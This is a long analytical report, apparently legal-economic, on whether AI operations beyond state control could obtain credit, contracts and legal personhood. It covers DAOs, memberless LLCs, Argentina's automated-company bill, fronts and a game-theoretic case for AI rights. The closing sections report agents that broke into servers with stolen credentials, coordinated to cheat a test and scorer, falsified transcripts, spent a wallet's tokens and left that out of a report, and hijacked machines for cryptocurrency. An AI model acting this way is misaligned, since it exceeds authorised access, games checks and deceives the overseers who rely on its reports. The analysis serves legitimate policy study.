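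Price manipulation causes similar trouble. In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg drove up the price of a token on Mango Markets, a trading and lending program, and borrowed about $110 million against his inflated holdings. The program ran as written. He later returned about $67 million. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2024, but a judge threw out the verdict the following year.

Physical property is harder to trade without courts. A program can transfer a token that represents a warehouse, but it can't evict the person inside. The token's value depends largely on whether the local land registry and courts will recognize its holder as the owner.

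Programs also rarely lend more than they can seize. A typical one might lend up to 80% of the value of the cryptocurrency a borrower locks up, and sell this collateral if its price falls too far. To borrow $40 million this way, Calder would have to lock up $50 million of cryptocurrency. Its bank lent to it because of its factory and expected profits, which a program can't seize. Some programs make "flash loans" without collateral, but these last for only a single transaction. If the borrower hasn't repaid by the end, the program cancels the whole transaction, including the loan.

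### The DAO reversal

Smart contracts follow their code even when the code contains a mistake. In 2016 investors put about $150 million worth of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into an investment fund called The DAO. Software ran the fund, and the fund's terms gave the code priority over any description of what the code did. The program paid out a withdrawal before it updated the investor's balance. On June 17 an attacker used this mistake to repeat a withdrawal request before the first withdrawal finished, and took about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million.

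The fund's rules kept the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used the time to write a change to the network's software that moved the ether to a new contract, from which investors could withdraw it. Most of the computers running the network adopted the change on July 20. A minority kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker still had the money.

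The DAO's investors got a remedy without a court, but only because enough people agreed to change the ledger. No rule entitled later victims to the same treatment. In November 2017 a user accidentally destroyed a shared program that many Ethereum wallets depended on, locking up about 514,000 ether, worth roughly $150 million, and the network did not restore the funds. The DAO was also subject to state scrutiny. In July 2017 the SEC concluded that its tokens were securities under federal law, even though software ran the fund.

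### Who can freeze the money

Traders who want to avoid large price swings often use stablecoins, tokens that an issuer promises to redeem for a dollar each. The value of stablecoins in circulation passed $300 billion in late 2025. The issuer keeps the matching dollars in banks and government bonds, so it depends on the ordinary legal system. It can usually also freeze tokens held at a particular address. Tether, the largest issuer, said it had frozen more than $3 billion of its tokens by the end of 2025.

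The GENIUS Act, signed on July 18, 2025, makes this power a legal requirement in the United States. Approved issuers must be technically able to obey lawful orders to freeze, seize or destroy tokens or block their transfer. Foreign issuers need the same ability if American exchanges are to offer their tokens. The act takes effect no later than January 18, 2027. Even a well-written smart contract that holds a stablecoin may therefore be unable to pay the party it owes if the issuer has frozen the money.

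Ether and bitcoin have no issuer that can do this, and some programs have no owner. In November 2024 an American appeals court held that the Treasury could not sanction the unchangeable programs of Tornado Cash, a service that mixed users' coins. The court reasoned that the programs were not property because nobody could own or control them. Governments can more easily act against the people behind a program. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the service's developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

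Courts can also help a cheated trader. A British law from December 2025 confirms that digital assets can be property even though they don't fit the traditional legal categories. A theft victim can ask an English court for an order against the thief or a stablecoin issuer, but the order is useful only if the court has power over one of them.

### Evidence that code has raised the limit

If code has made larger deals possible without courts, lenders should be willing to lend much more than the collateral is worth to borrowers no court can reach, and to keep doing so after some default. Attempts so far have relied on more than code. Maple Finance, a lending service on Ethereum, arranged loans to trading firms without full collateral. In December 2022 one borrower, Orthogonal Trading, defaulted on about $36 million. But the borrowers were known companies that had signed legal loan agreements,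 so the lenders could still go to court.

A useful measure of whether trade can grow large without courts is how much a seller could gain by cheating on its largest order, divided by its normal profit per order. Researchers could compare this ratio for similar sellers before and after a market adopted smart contracts. They would have to leave out sellers whom customers could sue and deals that a full deposit covered. The total value of trade on a blockchain would be much less useful, because a billion dollars of small, fully secured deals requires little trust.

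Physical goods would be the hardest test. A supplier might repeatedly ship $3 million of castings on credit to an AI operation that had no front, only a small deposit and no assets that a court or issuer could freeze. If many suppliers did this and were paid about as reliably as they are by ordinary companies, code would have supported a kind of trade that merchant networks and illegal markets have not clearly supported.

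## Whether an AI operation could obtain a legal person

A foundry would take less risk selling castings to an AI operation on credit if it could sue for payment. But it can sue only a legal person, so the operation would have to become one, gain control of a company, or work through a front.

### AI systems under present law

As of early December 2026, no AI system is known to be a legal person in any country. In 2017 Saudi Arabia gave "citizenship" to a humanoid robot called Sophia. The same year, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) calls such gestures publicity stunts.

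He thinks most legal systems could nevertheless make an AI system a legal person, since India has done so for temples and New Zealand for a river. He argues that no state has to do this, and that for now none should. He also expects that if one state did, others would probably recognize the new person. That may be too optimistic, because German courts refused to recognize Überseering, an ordinary Dutch company, only because its managers had moved, and an AI system would be a much more unusual case.

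The American states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny legal personhood to AI. Utah's law forbids government bodies to grant or recognize it, so a foreign registration would probably have little effect there. But people in Utah can still use software to run a company, and CNA reported in July 2026 that the state has a legal framework for businesses to experiment with AI.

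Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has tested the narrower question of whether an AI system can be an inventor or author. He named his system DABUS as the inventor of a food container and an emergency light. An American appeals court held in 2022 that only a human can be an inventor under the Patent Act, and the UK Supreme Court ruled similarly under British law in 2023. The British judges also rejected Thaler's argument that he owned the inventions because he owned the machine. In 2025 another American appeals court refused to let him register copyright in a picture that listed a different AI system as its author. South Africa granted a patent naming DABUS as the inventor, but its patent office doesn't examine whether inventions qualify for patents.

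These rulings interpret patent and copyright statutes and don't decide whether an AI system could own land or sign a lease. But they do mean that if an AI operation designed a better pump with no human inventor, nobody could validly patent it in America or Britain, and Calder could copy any pump it took apart.

### Who is bound when software makes a contract

Software can make a contract without being a party to it. If Calder's purchasing program accepts an offer from the foundry's sales program, the two companies have a contract even if no employee knew about the exchange. This is the rule under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted. Chesterman compares the program to a pen, because a slip of the pen binds the writer.

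In 2020, Singapore's highest court decided a more awkward case, in which a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine had led a customer's trading program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, arguing that they were a mistake. Most of the judges asked what the customer's programmer had known when he wrote the program, because the program did only what he had designed it to do. He had not expected anyone to trade by mistake, so the contracts stood. This method would work less well for an AI system whose behavior its makers can't predict.

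Companies have not escaped responsibility by blaming their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal understood the airline to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the idea.

All these rules assume that someone deployed the program. If the foundry agrees on a price with an AI operation that has no owner, operator or front, the law doesn't treat anyone else as a party to the contract, so the foundry has nobody to sue for the money, and the operation can't sue for the castings.

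### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that software could gain many of the benefits of personhood through a limited liability company, or LLC. An LLC is a registered legal person whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules in an operating agreement. In Bayern's example, the only member adopts an agreement that commits the company to act as a program directs, and then withdraws. If the company survives its only member's withdrawal, it can own property, sign contracts and sue, and no human member can change its instructions.

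Bayern's argument depends on how courts read the statutes. Under the model LLC law that many states have used, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. The law also lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change. The 90-day rule is not on that list, so Bayern treats it as a default that the founder can remove. He has also suggested that two LLCs could own each other, so that each would have a member.

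Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took the argument further in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He claimed that software could lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries. Companies can move their registration quickly, and governments often don't know who controls them. A state that banned control by software would lose business to one that didn't, so LoPucki doubted that any government could enforce a ban. He expected such companies to do best in crime, where they would have the greatest advantage over human-controlled companies.

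LoPucki was right that governments lack information. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. His point about competition is weaker, because other states might not accept charters from a state known for ownerless companies.

In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019), the lawyer Matthew Scherer disputed Bayern's reading of the statutes. The wording varies by state, and Delaware's LLC statute weakens Bayern's case because it defines a company as having at least one member. A company that loses its last member dissolves unless someone takes the member's place within the time allowed. Even under the model law, a judge could decide that an operating agreement, as an agreement among members, means little once there are none. No known court decision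 has upheld a permanently memberless company under software control.

A second difficulty is that companies need people for other purposes. The directors of a Delaware corporation must be human. An LLC has more freedom, but it still needs a registered agent, a human contact to obtain a federal tax number, and a lawyer to appear for it in most courts. A bank normally wants to identify a human who controls the company. Any of these people could resign, and a court could question them or order them to hand over records.

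The state that registered the company can also end its existence. Delaware's Attorney General can ask the Court of Chancery to cancel an LLC that abuses its powers, and a company that stops paying its annual tax eventually loses its registration. Even if Bayern's scheme worked as he describes, it would therefore create a legal person that a state could sue, fine and dissolve.

### Organizations that never registered

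Some blockchain businesses have operated without registering. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group whose members usually vote with digital tokens and carry out decisions through smart contracts. If staying unregistered meant avoiding liability, an AI operation might have little reason to obtain a charter.

In 2021, the founders of a cryptocurrency trading service transferred control of it to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), later named Ooki DAO, and told members that the change would protect it from regulators. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, sued the DAO the next year. The DAO had no office, so the judge let the agency deliver the court papers through the website's help chat and an online forum. He later held that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, a kind of group that needs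 no registration. The DAO never appeared in court, and in June 2023 the judge ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

The agency had argued that everyone who voted with Ooki tokens was personally liable, but the judgment was against the DAO and didn't settle which members owed what. In a separate case, users who lost money in a theft of about $55 million from the same service sued the organization and several people behind it. In 2023, a judge let them proceed with their claim that token holders were partners.

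A lawsuit against Lido DAO, which offers a service on the Ethereum blockchain, raised the possibility that large investors could be personally liable for its debts. The claimant had lost money on Lido's tokens. Under California law, people who run a business together for profit are generally partners, even if they did not intend to be, and partners are personally liable for the business's debts. In November 2024 the judge held that the complaint plausibly described Lido as a partnership and three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, as partners. He dismissed the claim against a fourth firm because the complaint did not show that it had taken enough part in running Lido. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's facts are true, so the ruling does not establish that the three firms owe anything.

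These cases would matter to anyone who joined an AI operation for a share of its profits. If the operation owed suppliers $5 million and only one of its human backers had money, the suppliers might try to collect the whole debt from that backer. But if no human or company took part in the operation, the suppliers would have no partners to sue.

### Argentina's automated companies

In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, wrote in the Financial Times that his government wanted to create "non-human corporations". His government had sent Congress a bill to replace the 1972 company law. According to El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar*, the bill defines an "automated company" as one that conducts its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operations. Its name would have to include the word "Automatizada".

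The bill would not make the software a legal person. The rights, duties and property would belong to the company, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*. Infobae's *Bullrich anunció cambios a la iniciativa de Sturzenegger sobre Sociedades* (2026) reports that Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister who promoted the bill, told senators that an automated company was a subtype of the ordinary share company, with all the same obligations. Diego Duprat, who helped write the bill, told CNA that such companies already exist in some forms, such as supermarkets without cashiers.

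Reports disagree about how much human involvement the original text required. According to CNA, an automated company would need a human administrator to oversee its operations. El Cronista reports that the text required human representatives only for DAOs, and merely made an automated company liable with its own assets for damage its systems caused. According to iProfesional, researchers at the University of Buenos Aires thought the text allowed AI agents to sit on a board in place of people. The text was probably unclear at best, because the government soon agreed to change it.

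La Nación's *Senado* (2026) reports that a Senate committee resumed debate on the bill in August. On August 20 Patricia Bullrich, who leads Milei's party in the Senate, said the government would make people more firmly responsible for automated companies. But she also said the board should include at least one "legal person" able to control the automated systems, and another company would meet that description. La Nación's *Cambios en el Senado* likewise reports that either a natural or a legal person would be enough. By the end of the month, El Cronista reported that the new text would require identifiable humans and that Sturzenegger had helped write it.

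The bill then stalled. On September 29, Infobae described it as on standby, and the ordinary session ended on November 30, apparently without a vote. Milei called Congress back for December, but the company bill is not among the 11 agenda items listed in Ámbito's *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más* (2026). Both chambers can consider only those items, according to El Litoral's *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira* (2026). The bill is therefore not law, though senators can probably return to it in 2027. Existing Argentine law does not allow a company without humans or other legal persons behind it, as El Cronista noted before the bill reached Congress.

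### The arguments over the bill

Milei's argument for the bill is mainly economic. He told investors that Argentina was "open for business", and his office said the aim was to make the country an attractive place to set up automated companies. This is the market for law that Romano described, with a national government as the seller. A corporate lawyer in Buenos Aires province told CNA that she had received more than a dozen inquiries about it. But Milei's office said that no company or investment commitment was connected to the bill. Lan Xuezhao, who invests in AI startups, thought the bill alone was unlikely to make Argentina an AI hub.

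The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that companies with "no human behind" them could become the most successful in the world, lobby politicians and sue people. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, shares this concern. In its *Should AIs be people too?* (2026), Mark Brakel argues that a firm could set up an AI entity to take risks the firm wouldn't take itself, and let the entity fail when something went wrong. He also doubts that a fine or the threat of being switched off would deter an AI system as punishment deters people. He thinks giving an AI system votes or free speech would be especially dangerous because it can copy itself thousands of times.

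Argentina's bill would not give automated companies a vote, so Brakel's worry about votes does not apply to it. In the United States, companies have a constitutional right to spend money on political speech, so Brakel's claim that their legal personhood stops well short of free speech is wrong there. Harari's concern about lobbying could therefore arise even if a legislature gave software-run companies no more rights than ordinary companies.

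The objection about liability is more persuasive, though it applies to ordinary companies too. Suppose Calder sets up an automated subsidiary with $1 million in assets, and its software causes $10 million of damage. The victims would normally recover at most 10% of their losses, unless a court held Calder responsible. Bullrich's change might give them a human to sue as well, but few administrators could pay the other $9 million. Compulsory insurance would help the victims more. Still, a human who could be sued would have a personal reason to supervise the software, and the Buenos Aires researchers warned that people too far removed from the consequences may supervise less.

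### A company that a state can dissolve

An automated company registered in Argentina would still be subject to state control, even if software made all its daily decisions, as software already does in much of securities trading. The company would have a registered address and property in its own name, and a court could fine it or seize that property. If the registry dissolved the company, it would eventually lose its power to sign contracts and sue.

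But a company's software can keep running after the company is dissolved. Suppose the company's AI system had copied itself to computers in another country and controlled the keys to $2 million in cryptocurrency. After the dissolution, the system might go on spending the coins, but a liquidator would take over the company's factory, bank account and unpaid invoices. The threat of dissolution is therefore strongest against an AI operation that depends on property and credit, and weak against one that needs only computing time and coins.

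A host state would have little interest in dissolving the operation's company, but foreign courts could still seize any property the company held in their countries.

### What a front gains for the operation

Most of these obstacles disappear if a human being or an ordinary company acts as a front. The front can lease servers, open a bank account, hire people and sue customers who don't pay. If the front owns a company, the company's property also has entity shielding. But a human front could not truthfully claim to have invented the operation's pump, so the operation would still have trouble with patents.

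When Calder's purchasing manager orders castings, the contract is between Calder and the foundry, because Calder is a legal person who can authorize her to act. An AI operation with no legal person can't authorize a front in this way, so the front itself will usually be bound by the contract. An English court applied similar reasoning in *Kelner v. Baxter* (1866), where three men had ordered wine on behalf of a hotel company that did not exist yet. The company failed after its guests had drunk the wine, and the men had to pay for it personally.

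The front therefore takes on the operation's debts and probably its tax bills. It may also commit a crime if it lies to a bank about who controls the account. An honest person would want a high fee for this, and many would refuse at any price.

In return, the front gains a lot of power over the operation. If it keeps the operation's money, the operation can't sue, because a promise to something with no legal existence gives nobody a right to enforce it. A trust wouldn't normally help, since a private trust needs a beneficiary who can go to court. Many American states make an exception for pets and let a judge appoint someone to enforce the trust. A legislature could do the same for AI systems, but the appointed person would also have power over the operation. Without such a law, the operation is worse off than English landowners of the early 1300s, who could at least own land themselves.

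Suppose a front earns $100,000 a year from the operation and values each year's fee at 0.9 times the previous one. By the formula for repeated deals, its future fees are worth $900,000 today. If the front holds $5 million in its own name, it gains $4.1 million by taking the money and forgoing the fees. The operation could raise the fee, but it would have to pay about $556,000 a year to make honesty worthwhile. It could also limit what the front holds, but it would then own less property and borrow less.

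Even an honest front can lose the property. If the front goes bankrupt, creditors can claim whatever the front owns personally, and if the front dies, heirs may inherit it. A front can also demand more money by threatening to go to the police. The operation has some leverage if the business earns nothing without its work, because a front who steals from it would lose that income. But a court can order the front to freeze an account, hand over records or sell a building, and can imprison a front who refuses, so a state can control the operation's property even if no state can find the software.

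## Which legal services an AI operation beyond state control would lose

Calder relies on nine services from the legal systems it uses. An AI operation in its place would lose some outright and have weaker versions of others. How much it lost would depend on whether it operated without a legal person, worked through a front, or had a host state that registered a company for it.

| Service | No legal person | With a front | With a host state |
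|---|---|---|---|
| Legal person | none | the front's, not the operation's | a local company, which other states may not recognize |
| Entity shielding | none | works if the front holds assets through a company | works at home, and abroad only where courts recognize the company |
| Enforceable contracts | none | the front can sue outsiders, but the operation can't sue the front | enforceable in the host's courts, doubtful elsewhere |
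| Secured credit | only against cryptocurrency it locks up first | available at a higher price | mostly from lenders who trust the host |
| Title to land and machines | none | belongs to the front | good at home while the government respects it |
| Intellectual property | secrecy only | patents and copyright only where a human did enough of the creative work | whatever the host grants, which other states can ignore |
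| Courts and arbitration | none | open to the front | the host's courts, with doubtful enforcement abroad |
| Treaty claims | none | possible if the front has the right nationality | possible if the other treaty state accepts the company |
| Protection against theft and seizure | encryption, backups and spare copies | police protect the front's property but can also seize it | protection from everyone except the host |

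Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, note that under current law the owner of an AI system can take whatever it earns. An operation with no owner would not face that risk, but it would have no claim for damages if someone wiped its servers or emptied its accounts.

Secrecy can replace some intellectual property protection. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines software that runs a medical diagnosis business and keeps its method secret because it can't own a patent. Secrecy works for a service like this because customers see only the results, but not for a product like a pump, which a buyer can take apart and copy.

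### Building a data center

Suppose an operation tests other companies' software and rents all its computing power. It earns $24 million a year, pays $15 million for computing and $3 million for everything else, and saves the remaining $6 million. It has $10 million in cryptocurrency and wants to build a $40 million data center, so it needs to borrow $30 million. The data center would cut its costs by $7 million a year, after the expense of power, staff and replacement machines.

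The existing business could survive without a legal person. If the operation pays for computing a week in advance, it loses about $290,000 if a provider takes the money and cuts off service. Customers can pay up front for small jobs. If they pay afterwards and 5% of them never do, the operation can't sue, so it has to charge the others about 5.3% more. Larger service contracts are harder. For example, a hospital that wants $2 million in compensation if the software fails would probably insist that the operation lock up the money first.

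The loan is harder still. Let p be the chance that the borrower fails to repay within a year, and R the share of the loan that the lender recovers if that happens. A lender whose own money costs 5% breaks even at the interest rate r for which

(1 − p)(1 + r) + p × R = 1.05.

Suppose a business has a 5% chance of failing each year, whoever runs it. If an AI operation runs it through a front, there is an additional 5% chance that the police seize the building. If the operation is based in a host state, there is a 10% chance that the government takes the building, and a foreign lender recovers little. If the operation has no legal person, seizure and outright refusal to pay bring the total risk to 20%, and the lender recovers nothing.

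| Borrower | p | R | Interest rate | Interest per year | Left from the $7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | 5% | 50% | 7.9% | $2.4 million | $4.6 million |
| Front | 10% | 50% | 11.1% | $3.3 million | $3.7 million |
| Company in a host state | 15% | 20% | 20% | $6 million | $1 million |
| No legal person | 20% | 0% | 31.3% | $9.4 million | a loss of $2.4 million |

The risk of seizure costs the front about $1 million a year in extra interest. The front would own a building worth $10 million more than its debt. A front who values each year's fee at 0.9 times the previous one would need about $1.1 million a year to stay honest, by the formula for repeated deals. A 5% chance of losing its own $10 million to the police costs the operation another $500,000 a year on average. That leaves the operation about $2.1 million better off than if it kept renting.

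Paying off the loan would make the operation worse off. The front would then own $40 million free of debt and need about $4.4 million a year to stay honest. The risk of seizure would cost another $2 million a year, leaving only about $600,000 of the yearly saving.

In the host state, a 10% chance each year that the government takes the operation's $10 million means an average loss of $1 million a year, roughly equal to the remaining $1 million. The project is therefore hardly worth doing unless the host can convince people it will keep its promises, which Sealand couldn't do for HavenCo.

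The project fails without a legal person. The operation would gain from the loan only at an interest rate below 23.3%, so the lender would have to believe the chance of losing its money was under 15%. But a borrower that no court can reach could gain $30 million by not repaying. The illegal businesses Reuter studied had similar trouble borrowing and used their profits to grow instead. The operation could save the $30 million in five years, but someone else would still have to own the land.

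An operation beyond state control might avoid tax, which Fagan worries could let untraceable software undercut taxed competitors. At the American federal rate of 21%, an ordinary company with the same $6 million profit would owe about $1.3 million. But if that company borrowed to build the data center, its profit would rise to about $10.6 million, or $8.4 million after tax, so in this example access to credit is worth more than freedom from tax.

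### Who would own the operation's assets

The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns an AI agent that another agent created without human instructions. Fagan thinks such an agent can have an owner under ordinary property law. If the new agent can be traced to the company that built its parent, he would apply accession, the rule that gives a calf to the owner of the cow. The company would own the new agent and everything it earned. Fagan favors this mainly because companies would invest less in building such systems if they could lose the results.

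If nobody can trace the agent, Fagan would look at where it runs. An agent on servers that only one firm uses would belong to that firm. On a cloud service, which rents computers to many customers, it would belong to the first person to decrypt it and take control, much as a wild animal belongs to the hunter who catches it. Fagan sees no reason to favor the cloud provider, which did nothing to attract the agent and doesn't control it. If catching an agent costs more than it is worth, governments or charities could offer a bounty. He opposes automatic government ownership because the government wouldn't control the agent until someone caught it, and other people would have less reason to try.

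This is only a proposal. Breaking into someone's cloud account is a crime in the United States, and Fagan accepts that the law would have to change before people could hunt for agents there.

Under Fagan's rules, the first taker could claim the operation's software while the operation rents cloud computers. Oddly, this would change if a front built a data center on land it owned. The front would own the building under the ordinary rule for things attached to land, and as the only user of the servers, it would also own any untraceable software on them under Fagan's server rule.

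The comparison with hunting works less well for software that copies itself. A hunter who catches an elk has all of it, but someone who decrypts one copy of an agent may leave a thousand others running, and one of those may hold the keys to the agent's coins. If two people each captured a copy, both could claim the coins. Fagan makes a similar argument against legal personhood for AI systems, which could hide their income in untraceable copies.

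### Why promises might prevent a fight

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think safety is at stake as well as commerce. They consider future AI systems that are roughly as capable as people but have different goals. Under present law, a company that owns such a system can delete or retrain it, and the police would help if it resisted. In their game-theoretic model, humans and AI systems therefore each have a reason to disable the other first.

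| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is therefore better for the AIs whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have got 3,000 if both had held back.

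A legal right not to be deleted would not reliably solve this. The AIs would accept human control only if they got more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and humans would prefer control to leaving the AIs alone only if they kept more than 3,000. A total of 5,000 is enough for both. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999, the first matrix would still lead to war, and no division could satisfy both sides.

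Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A single trade has the same structure as the larger conflict. If both sides are honest, each gets 3. If one side cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing, so cautious traders don't deal and get 1 each. If a court makes the cheat pay, the cheat's payoff falls from 5 to 2, and honesty becomes the better choice. After 1,667 honest trades, each side has earned 5,001, which raises the payoff for peace in the matrix from 3,000 to more than 5,000. Neither side then gains by attacking a partner that keeps trading.

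The model leaves out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less. Including it can mean that no number of trades is enough, though Salib and Goldstein say it would generally just require more of them. If each trade is worth d times the one before, an endless series adds up to 3/(1 − d), which is less than 5,000 unless d is at least 0.9994. That means valuing next year's gains at about 80% of this year's if trades are daily, which seems reasonable, but at more than 99% if they are monthly.

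Contracts also don't rule out war. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking first, so peace requires each side to believe that the other will keep trading. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting AIs rights would itself help show that humans intended to trade.

Trade also has to remain worthwhile as AIs improve. Suppose an AI system earns $1,000 an hour by designing drugs and could guard its own servers twice as well as a person. It would still gain by paying two people $30 an hour each to guard them. But if AIs came to need energy that people also need to survive, or had so much computing power that they could do every task without giving up other work, they might do better without humans. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument would then fail.

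Perhaps the most serious objection is that rights would let dangerous systems get rich and buy weapons or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight. They also argue that a conflict would happen anyway without rights, so at worst rights would delay it. This second argument depends heavily on the first matrix. If AIs didn't start a war because they expected to lose, rights might add to their power without preventing any conflict.

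Courts make trade safe only if they can punish both sides. If a court can punish the human buyer but not an AI operation beyond state control, the operation can still profit by taking the money and delivering nothing. Buyers would expect this and refuse to pay first. To make its promises believable, the operation would have to keep enough property where a court could seize it, which would put it partly back under state control.

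### Copies that cooperate and operations that steal

The less an AI operation relies on outsiders, the less it would lose by working without a legal system. Salib and Goldstein note that if many copies of an AI system have identical goals and can coordinate, it makes sense to treat them as a single decision-maker. Such copies could divide up work and share money without contracts, just as a company's sales department doesn't need a contract with its factory. The operation's losses would come from its dealings with people who supply chips, electricity, land and credit.

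This assumes that the copies pursue the same result. If each seeks computing time for itself, their goals conflict even though their code is identical. Their goals must also stay the same as they learn different things, and each copy must be able to recognize an impostor.

In July 2026, agents cooperated on a large scale without contracts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an inquiry Greenblatt conducted with METR, which tests AI systems. METR reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate test environments had used a message board without authorization. Within four hours, they had developed a way to cheat on their test, and they then spent days trying to trick the program that scored it.

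The agents did not all agree, however. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes a passage about one agent that called another's actions malicious and refused to join in. noze also reports that the investigators found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were fake. If agents can falsify their records, lenders will find it hard to audit them.

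An operation could also steal what it needs, since it can use a stolen computer without legally owning it. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* describes a campaign that the security company Symantec found in 2026. An AI agent hijacked other people's AI systems and used them to produce cryptocurrency, while the victims paid for the computing. The agent was allowed to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Symantec thought its makers had designed it to sustain itself, so that each theft could fund the next. But people built the agent and ran the campaign, so a state could still prosecute them if it found them.

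An operation that runs on stolen computers has to replace them as fast as their owners recover them. If owners take ten days on average to recover a machine, an operation that uses 1,000 of them has to steal 100 new ones every day. A data center is harder to keep because it can't move and needs a steady supply of electricity. The operation would have to defend the site against the police and perhaps an army. It also couldn't sell or mortgage the building to anyone who wanted a court to uphold the deal.

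### Incidents up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a self-supporting AI operation beyond state control. An operation would count as self-supporting only if its agents paid for their own computing over a long period.

Agents have repeatedly gone beyond what their makers authorized. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers. The Hindustan Times reports that the break-in lasted from July 11 to 13, but that OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until July 19. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. OpenAI therefore lacked control of the situation for about a week, though it remained legally answerable.

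Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists other incidents from 2026. Anthropic's Claude models and a Google Gemini model each got into the systems of three outside organizations, and an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government website with health insurance statistics. Many of the listed incidents happened during tests, and all the agents had identifiable makers. On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. The agent never ran them, the Hindustan Times reports.

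Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes an agent that took tokens without permission. On June 26, the agent needed tokens, which had no monetary value, for a task on a test version of Ethereum. It found a wallet that wasn't its own, considered whether using it was ethical, decided that the tokens were "effectively abandoned" and spent some. It left the tokens' source out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered what had happened only three months later. Even under Fagan's rule for untraceable agents, a taker needs more than a guess that nobody owns the property.

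The closest claim to a sighting of an independent group comes from *Rogue AI's Day at the Zoo* (2026), published by the investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily. The newsletter was promoting its own AI product, so the claim needs independent confirmation. It reports that researchers hid an email address in web pages and received 33 messages from what they called a fleet of rogue Chinese agents, which asked for help answering questions about a map service. The researchers traced the agents to servers owned by the Chinese technology company Tencent. Tencent also rents servers to other businesses, so the agents may have belonged to a customer, but either way investigators would have had a company to question.
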